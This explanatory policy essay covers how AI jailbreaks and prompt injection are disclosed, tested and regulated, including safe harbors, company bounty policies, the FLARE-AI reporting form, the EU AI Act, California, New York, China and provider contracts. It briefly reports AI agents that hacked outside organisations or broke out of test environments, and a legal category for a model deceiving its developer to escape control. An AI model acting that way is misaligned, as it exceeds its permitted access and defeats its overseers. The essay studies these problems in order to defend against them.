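Companies may find it hard to tell in advance which accounts belong to real researchers. They could let universities and non-profit groups vet the researchers instead. Each institution would get its own access keys, choose its researchers and answer for any misuse. This would make it harder for a company to favour friendly researchers, although it could still do so by choosing friendly institutions.

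OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety. It currently bans unsolicited safety testing, so it is unclear how much of that protection remains.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) released the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made text for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, adds that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards.

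HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, for ordinary security research, by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Companies that adopt it get a badge on their programme page. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, General Motors and others as customers who trust HackerOne with their security, but it doesn't name any adopters of the AI safe harbor, so researchers have to check each programme's page for the badge.

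The text also has limits that a company can't remove by signing it. It applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model may be able to authorise tests of its own product, but probably not of the underlying model. A private promise also can't bind prosecutors. In some places it is a crime to make a model generate certain images, even for testing, and only a government can protect testers from prosecution for that.

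HackerOne says that adopting the safe harbor does not change a programme's scope, the list of things the company has invited people to test. A programme could therefore display the badge and still leave a particular model off its list. The announcement does not commit companies to keeping a researcher's account open, so the technical side of the 2024 proposal remains largely up to each company.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions their work, which for some is only five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove that a weakness exists and to coordinate with the company before publishing. These arrangements protect the researchers who take part, but they leave the companies with considerable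 influence over what outsiders examine.

### A study of 264 companies' disclosure policies

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits still needs somewhere to send a report. Piao and colleagues looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities, using lists from the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites and bounty platforms, coded the policies they found, and used archived versions to trace changes up to August 2025.

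The study found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Most of the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Developers of general models did better, with 48% mentioning AI risks and only 8% lacking a channel.

The team then counted how often the policies that mentioned AI accepted or excluded particular problems.

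| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accepted reports of AI problems that resembled traditional security failures, such as leaks of customer data, and they took care to protect their own models from copying. They were much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks, even though a jailbreak and a prompt injection can use similar wording. One reason is probably that prompt injection harms an innocent user, whereas in a jailbreak the user causes the trouble.

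The figures for jailbreaks come from only 11 policies, so they suggest a tendency, not a reliable rate. Companies may also handle reports of problems that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no rule on AI weaknesses but still fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Policies were also changing quickly, with 70% of all mentions of AI appearing in 2023 and 2024.

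The researchers compared the policies with public records of 320 AI incidents involving these companies. Problems with content, such as toxic or misleading answers, made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Newspapers are more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired security hole, so the incident records may exaggerate the gap. Even so, the comparison suggests that bug bounties miss much of what goes wrong in public.

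### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its rewards because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" (quoted in Piao and colleagues). It treats jailbreaks as content problems and directs reports about them to a separate channel.

The first part relies on the traditional meaning of a vulnerability in computer security, which is a flaw that lets an attacker do something to somebody else, such as read their email or take over their computer. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets an answer in their own window, and no other customer loses anything. Piao and colleagues compare this to spell-checkers, since nobody expects their makers to stop them from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. The Copyright Office's reasoning supports this view, since it regarded a jailbreak prompt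 as an ordinary prompt that breaks the company's terms.

Disguises are also harder to fix than normal bugs. A programmer can often fix a normal bug by changing a few lines of code, and then test the fix. Changing how a model responds may require retraining it or adding a classifier, and the next disguise may still get through. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour suit bug bounties poorly, because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A company that paid for every successful rewording might spend a lot of money without learning much.

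Those who want companies to accept jailbreak reports can answer that the harm often happens outside the session. The victims of the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, were other organisations, not other Claude users. The FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues avoids the difficulty by defining a flaw in a way that doesn't require a victim among the users.

Individual repairs are still useful even though complete prevention is impossible. Software companies pay for bug reports even though nobody can make a large program completely secure. Anthropic expanded its bug bounty to cover jailbreaks because it believed that safeguards improve with attention. After an outside report, it added a classifier to Fable 5 that worked, although it had some downside for honest users.

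Google's argument is persuasive for a trick that makes a chatbot swear, but much less so for a universal jailbreak that gets it to help with serious crimes. A company can base its rewards on how serious each jailbreak is, if people can agree on that.

The disagreement is also narrower than the word "excluded" suggests, because some companies accept reports they won't pay for. Google still takes reports of jailbreaks, though it doesn't pay for them through its reward programme. Eight companies in the study, including OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub, sent people reporting AI problems to an unpaid channel such as an online form or a contact address. An unpaid form may suit an academic who wants to publish, but it gives a professional bug hunter little reason to spend a week on the problem. Piao and colleagues don't ask companies to pay for reports of content problems, but recommend that they at least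 collect them and track the trends.

A company that builds its product on another company's model may be unable to fix a flaw reported to it. The study recommends that it either pass the report to the model's developer or tell researchers which model it uses, so that they can report the flaw themselves.

### One report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, a free online reporting system, is an attempt to put this shared reporting into practice. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems before building it, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several public databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on a form from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Almost none included a question about whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients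 said they needed this information to prioritise reports.

Many AI researchers had never heard of the developers' reporting channels, and even more had never heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They believe this is partly why many jailbreaks end up on social media.

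Suppose a researcher discovers that one role-play disguise works on chatbots from three companies. To report it through FLARE-AI, she would complete an eight-step form. She first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm (no), whether someone with bad intentions could use it (yes), and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (no). Because she answered yes to the second question, she sees further questions about malicious use that someone reporting an accidental error, for example, would not see.

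She then selects the affected products. Developers told the form's designers that they could not find a fault from a model's name alone. They also need the version and how she reached it, for example through a website or another company's app. The form links to the relevant usage policies so she can say which rules the answers broke. She describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and chooses from standard lists of flaws and harms. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can fill in up to 30 to help the recipients more.

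At the end, FLARE-AI produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on her answers. In this case they would include the three developers and probably a coordinator and an incident database. She can change the selection, or download the report and send it herself. The system does not store a copy by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

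If she had said that the flaw involved child sexual abuse material, the form would have rejected the report and directed her to the proper authorities. Possessing such material can be a crime even if it is kept as evidence, and few existing systems warn people about this.

So far, the last step only partly works. When Zhu and colleagues released the system on 1 July 2026, they described it as a demo that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the researcher gets a finished report and a list of recipients, so she writes the report only once but has to send it herself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design, but that is a smaller commitment than agreeing to act on the reports.

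There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, and the team fixed confusing terms and added missing options. Its designers leave a larger test comparing it with existing systems to future work.

CERT/CC took part in the design and already accepts reports about any company's AI systems. It could do much of what supporters want from a new coordination centre, with the advantage that software companies have dealt with it for decades. Few AI researchers know about it, but a link from a form they do use might help.

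### When a company ignores a report

Coordinated disclosure depends on the company responding. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that reported a hidden-character attack on several companies' language systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Of the policies in the study that mention AI, 65% include a timeframe for replying to or dealing with a report, compared with 31% of those that don't mention AI.

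A safe harbor doesn't solve this problem, because it limits what a company may do to the researcher but doesn't require the company to do anything with the finding. The researcher can publish after the embargo ends, which puts pressure on the company but may also give attackers a disguise that still works.

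## The case for making adversarial testing a legal duty

Supporters of a legal duty want to require providers to search for disguises that get harmful requests past a model, both before they release it and while people use it. Researchers can put pressure on a company by threatening to publish what they find, but they can't make the company look for flaws itself.

Supporters of a legal duty argue mainly that competition discourages thorough testing. Adversarial testing requires skilled people, computing time and weeks in which the model earns nothing. If two companies have similar models ready for sale and only one spends another month trying to break its own safeguards, the other signs up the customers first. Each company therefore has a reason to stop early, even if both would prefer everyone to test for the extra month. A law that applies to both removes this disadvantage.

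Providers also bear only part of the harm from a failure. When a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write malware, most of the victims have no connection to the company that developed the model. A provider that considers only its own losses will test less than the possible harm justifies.

There is some evidence that companies test too little. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public, so a determined tester at either company could have found them too. But the companies may have run such tests and released the models anyway, in which case a duty only to test would not have prevented the release.

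They also cite grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI rules. In summer 2026 its expert panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a D−. The grades are the judgments of a panel the institute chose, but one would expect such differences if testing depends on each company's willingness to pay for it.

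### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to test them. These are roughly the most advanced models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. Under *Article 55*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

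Under the article, the purpose of testing is to identify and reduce systemic risks, so a disguised request that only makes a chatbot swear is probably outside its scope. The article doesn't specify a number of tests, a technique or a pass mark.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, providers of these models must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, measurements and results. "Where applicable", they must also describe their arrangements for internal or external adversarial testing. Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for all these models, so the phrase "where applicable" can hardly excuse a company from doing any. The AI Office can ask for these descriptions, but the public has no right to see them.

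Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of a model. They must also look for other risks.

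Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. They must test those safeguards in proportion to how much they rely on them. For instance, one company may argue that its model is safe because it knows too little about pathogens to help anyone make a weapon. Another may admit that its model knows enough, but argue that filters will stop it from answering. The second company's argument fails if the filters fail, so it has to test them much more thoroughly.

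The testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers the company worries about. They must also consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Where appropriate, testers also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they can see what a successful attacker would obtain.

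The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set itself in advance. It must leave a margin in case people get round its safeguards, and it may not release the model if the risk is too high. It explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. A company can therefore release a model with a working jailbreak that it knows about, if it can justify doing so.

### Outside evaluators under the code

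A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, so the code also requires evaluations by outsiders who don't depend on the company financially. A company may skip these evaluations only if its model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty.

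Who counts as a qualified external evaluator is still unsettled. The AI Office held a workshop on the question and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues also included something close to a safe harbor. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

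This covers both promises that researchers asked for in 2024, and a regulator can check whether the company keeps them. But it protects only evaluators who have been through the company's selection process. Someone who tries a jailbreak on ChatGPT without asking is probably still subject to OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission has done

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Article 55 applies to companies whether or not they sign, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply.

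The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, so it may no longer save money by skipping a month of tests.

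How seriously companies take this threat will depend partly on the regulator's capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The office also opened separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which may give researchers a way to report companies that ignore them.

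In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, discussed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links the requests to incidents in which the two companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

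Those incidents involved agents that broke out of tests or gained access they should not have had, rather than users who disguised a request. They matter here because they are the first test of how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. So far the Commission has mostly used its mildest power, which is to ask questions.

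### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required extensive testing before and after a model's launch, but the governor vetoed it. Its replacement, SB 53, requires disclosure instead and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside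 evaluators were involved.

California's SB 53 has "no rigid testing regime", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A company chooses its own tests, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks its published framework. The law also extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so staff who report that their company skipped a promised test have some protection.

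Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents too. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so a company can describe a failure without its report being released under that law.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to bring it close to California's law, and like that law, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

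### A working jailbreak with no victim

Suppose a researcher shows a provider a universal jailbreak that gets its model to help with malware and weapons. She keeps it confidential, and nobody has been harmed. Does the provider have to tell the authorities?

In the EU, it doesn't have to report her finding as a serious incident. The code's reporting deadlines depend on what the model led to: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A demonstration that causes none of these would at most be a "near miss", which the code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own.

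The AI Office may still learn of the jailbreak through the company's Model Report. The company has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for example because of a near miss. A universal jailbreak would undermine an argument that filters would keep a dangerous model safe, so a company that had made this argument should tell the office. The jailbreak might not affect an argument that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

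This route is slow and gives the company a lot of discretion. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then five business days to send it. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months in most circumstances, so the regulator might first learn about a jailbreak found in January from an update in June.

In California, a developer would almost certainly not have to report a jailbreak that a researcher found. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer in order to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak does not fit this category because the user deceives the model. The researcher could still report the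 finding to the state herself, but it would not fit the definition any better.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if the failure was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak could well have met that test. Later amendments largely adopted California's approach, so a universal jailbreak probably doesn't qualify in New York now either.

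Under these laws, regulators therefore learn about many dangerous jailbreaks only after someone has used one. A practical reason is that companies find jailbreaks constantly, and an office with 36 evaluators could not do much with a report on every one. A duty to report only universal jailbreaks, or only those that give real help with mass-casualty weapons, would be easier to manage, but it would require a shared measure of how serious a jailbreak is.

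### China's question banks

China sets the size of the test and the pass mark. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to conduct a security assessment. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the test details in February 2024. A national standard with the same basic design, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

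A provider has to prepare a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 listed risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". It needs two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one containing questions that the model should refuse and the other containing questions it should answer. The 2024 document then sets these minimum requirements:

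| What the test measures | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers legitimate questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

China's limit on refusing legitimate questions stops a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything. The EU and California have no equivalent. In the terms of the password-game study, China sets a minimum for usefulness as well as for security, while the EU lets each provider choose the balance.

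Fixed numbers make it easy for a company to know what it must do and for an official to check compliance, but they are less useful against disguised requests. A model can pass while answering 15 of the 300 forbidden questions, and an attacker who finds one disguise that works can reuse it. If the questions are worded plainly, a high score is also weak evidence of how the model responds to the same questions written as a story or a cipher. And because the provider prepares the question banks, it can train its model on very similar questions.

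China's rules are stricter about reporting. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining), and report it to the authorities. As worded, the measures could require a provider to report a researcher's demonstration even if it harmed nobody. But "illegal content" in China includes political speech that other countries protect, so the same duty also helps the government censor.

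### Three bills in Congress

No federal statute in the United States requires adversarial testing, and a June 2026 executive order provided only for a voluntary framework. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

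Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the bill, evaluators could report that a model was easy to jailbreak, but the company would not have to meet a set level of resistance.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is the most direct way to address competition, because no covered company could gain customers by releasing early. But every covered company would also have to wait for the regulator, so an understaffed office could delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

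The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see the tests that went badly as well as the ones a company chose to write up. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is unclear whether this would cover jailbreaks, since a jailbroken model does what its user intended, even if its developer didn't intend it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

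### Testing for child abuse imagery

Testing whether a disguised request can make an image generator produce child sexual abuse material may itself be illegal, because the tester has to make the request and see what comes back. If the safeguard works, there is no image and probably no offence, but if it fails, the tester may have committed a crime by creating and possessing the material. The legal risk to testers is therefore greatest when they find a failure the company needs to know about.

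A July 2026 EU regulation makes this problem more urgent. It amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate this material, according to the text included in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Unlike Article 55, which covers only the most capable models, the ban covers AI systems of all sizes.

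A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for the purpose. It also breaks the rule if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that such misuse includes getting round the safeguards. When someone reports a disguise that works, the provider should therefore take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system. This duty goes further than what SB 53 requires after an ordinary jailbreak report, although the provider doesn't have to notify a regulator.

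The regulation also divides responsibility between the provider and the user. An organisation or professional who gets round the safeguards to make such material breaks the ban on use, even if the provider's safeguards were adequate. If the safeguards were inadequate, both may have broken the law. This division is clearer than the one in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

Adequate safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A company would normally demonstrate this by attacking its own system. The ban makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, so a tester's protection depends on the country. A company with offices in several member states may be able to run a test in one but not another.

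Companies can do some of the work indirectly by removing abuse material from the training data, checking that filters block the relevant requests, and testing whether related but lawful requests get through. None of this fully replaces trying to defeat the finished product's safeguards, because a weakness may appear only when all the parts work together.

Britain has proposed a more direct solution. In November 2025, the government put forward an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online. Subject to conditions, these testers could examine models for this material without committing an offence. But the scheme would not protect someone without authorisation who came across such a flaw by accident.

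### Will the rules go out of date?

Article 55 names no technique and requires methods that reflect the state of the art. The code defines that as the forefront of research, beyond current best practice, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be good enough now. This weakens the objection that lawmakers will write rules for today's disguises and attackers will move on, which critics raise and which is strong against a fixed list of questions.

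With flexible wording, a company can't be certain that it has complied, and it may disagree with the regulator about whether a method published last month already counts. Smaller companies will find it harder than large ones to pay lawyers and researchers to follow the field, although the code lets them file less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

A law's scope can also become outdated, even if the law is flexible about methods. Legislators wrote the Act's rules for models that companies place on the market. Within weeks of gaining its powers, the Commission was asking about agents that had caused trouble during tests, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

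### Will companies just produce paperwork?

A duty to document tests can reward companies for writing good documents. SB 53 is especially open to this objection because it holds companies to frameworks they wrote themselves, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise as little as possible. Publication creates some pressure to promise more, since researchers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks, but they can't see the tests.

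The EU code gives the regulator more to check. The Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official can see from these samples whether the testers tried inventive disguises or just reworded the same blunt question. The Commission can also test the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how companies must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

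Whether this works depends on how often the Commission uses the power. If its staff mainly read reports, companies will learn to write reports that satisfy them. A few unannounced tests with current jailbreaks would give companies a better reason to fix their models.

### Fear of liability and Illinois SB 3444

A company that records its model's weaknesses creates evidence that someone could use against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They argue that this gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports of jailbreaks. The family in *Raine* is already citing OpenAI's records against the company.

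Their evidence that companies behave this way is weaker. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of a lawsuit could explain that, but so could nobody checking the inbox. The two writers acknowledge that under-resourced or disorganised safety teams may be part of the reason.

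They also point to a dispute over SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI backed away from its support after a public backlash.

The dispute shows that leading companies care enough about liability to lobby over it, but not that they hide flaws because of it. A broad limit on liability would also be a poor way to encourage honest records. A company that faced no lawsuit might record more of its failures, but would have less reason to prevent them. If companies already test too little because other people bear the harm, protecting them from those people's claims would make the problem worse.

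A legal duty to test answers part of the objection. A cautious company may prefer not to know about flaws if recording them is optional, but when the law requires records, failing to keep them is also a violation. The EU code also tries to reduce companies' fear of reporting by recognising that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". California keeps incident reports out of public-records requests. Neither measure necessarily stops a court from ordering a company to hand over its own files in a lawsuit.

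Lawmakers could limit the use of adversarial testing records as evidence in lawsuits while still holding developers liable for harm. American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since 2005. When a hospital reports an error to a registered patient safety organisation, the injured patient generally can't use the report as evidence, but can still sue and prove the injury from the ordinary medical records.

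## The case for letting customers demand evidence by contract

A company that buys access to a model can ask the provider how it tested the model, and choose another provider if the answer is poor, without waiting for a legislature. People who favour this route argue that deployers know their own risks better than a regulator does and have to face their customers when a product fails. Deployers can also change a contract at the next renewal, while a law may take years.

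The argument that customers know their own risks is probably the best of these. California's law and the EU code focus on very large-scale harm. A hospital or a shop worries about much smaller failures, which tests for catastrophes may not cover.

Take a mid-sized European bank that wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts, cards and loans. It plans to buy access to a large provider's model and add its own instructions and filters. Someone might pose as a branch manager to learn how the bank checks for fraud, or ask for a phishing email in the bank's style and call it staff training. Before signing, the bank asks the provider for:

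- the scope and date of its latest adversarial tests
- details of any outside testers
- notice of serious jailbreaks
- deadlines for repairing them
- notice when the safeguards change
- permission to run its own tests

### What EU law entitles the bank to

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build those models into their own systems. The minimum, listed in Annex XII, includes the tasks the model is meant for, the usage policy, the release date, the formats it accepts, the licence and some information about the training data. Adversarial testing appears only in Annex XI, which covers information for the regulator, so these companies have no clear right to the test results.

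The bank's one argument is that, under Article 53, the information must give companies like the bank a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and being easy to jailbreak is surely a limitation. Companies that signed the code of practice have also agreed to answer requests for further information needed for that understanding, normally within 14 days. A provider could satisfy such a request with a general paragraph, but the bank loses nothing by asking.

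### What the standard terms promise

Neither OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 nor Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contains a promise that a model will resist disguised requests. Both companies provide their services "as is" and make the customer responsible for judging whether the answers suit its purpose. OpenAI does warrant that its services will broadly match its documentation, including published documentation, so if it published a specific figure for resistance to jailbreaks, a customer might argue that the warranty covered it. But OpenAI declines to guarantee that it will correct defects.

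OpenAI replaced this agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The version the US government approved in April 2026 keeps all these clauses.

Both providers generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost business. If the bank pays €200,000 a year and a failure costs it €5 million, it could normally recover at most €200,000, and only after showing that the provider was legally at fault.

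The indemnities, which are promises to cover claims by third parties, favour the provider even more. OpenAI and Anthropic protect customers against intellectual property claims. In return, the customer protects OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own application, and Anthropic against claims related to use that breaks its usage policy, including use by the customer's users. The 12-month cap does not apply to these promises. If a stranger jailbreaks the bank's assistant and uses the answer to defraud a pensioner, who then sues the provider, the bank might have to pay for the provider's defence and any damages, without limit.

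If a customer asks in writing, OpenAI will provide, once a year, a confidential report by an independent auditor on its security controls. Anthropic also offers audit reports, including SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These reports help the bank judge whether its data is safe with the provider, but they aren't designed to show how the model responds to a role-play.

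The bank gets little notice of changes either. OpenAI tells customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. A weaker classifier lets more requests through, so it would not obviously count as a reduction. Customers can also leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures as a whole, but they must do so within five business days of the update, which OpenAI does not promise to announce. Anthropic emails customers when it changes its terms or usage policy, but it can change a classifier without changing either.

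Many companies buy models through a cloud reseller, which adds another set of rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, forbids customers from intentionally bypassing safety filters or letting others do so. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require anyone who uses Claude through such a platform to also follow its policies, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the platform.

Anthropic may also keep and review what customers send to and receive from models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had agreed not to retain their data. A bank with confidentiality duties would want to know before signing whether its model is a Covered Model.

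### What the bank must do in return

If the bank uses Claude, it has to tell customers they are talking to an AI. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review any recommendation to refuse a loan or buy a particular investment before the bank acts on it or passes it on. General explanations of how loans or investments work are exempt, so the bank can avoid much of this work by limiting its assistant to them.

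The bank is also responsible for strangers who misuse its assistant. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation repeatedly sends GPT-5 requests that a classifier rates as high-risk, OpenAI first returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. A few persistent attackers could therefore cut off the assistant for every customer. The bank can reduce this risk by attaching a coded user identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI block only that user.

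Providers also use their contracts to make customers adopt safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose their protection against copyright claims over the model's answers if they or their users disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Under its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, Microsoft protects a customer against copyright claims only if the customer has evidence that it tested its own product for output that reproduces other people's material, for example by guided red-teaming. Jailbreaks are harder to specify than copyright violations, where the customer can look for a recognisable text. But the requirement shows that a large supplier considers adversarial testing definite enough to put in a contract.

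### Can the bank attack its own assistant?

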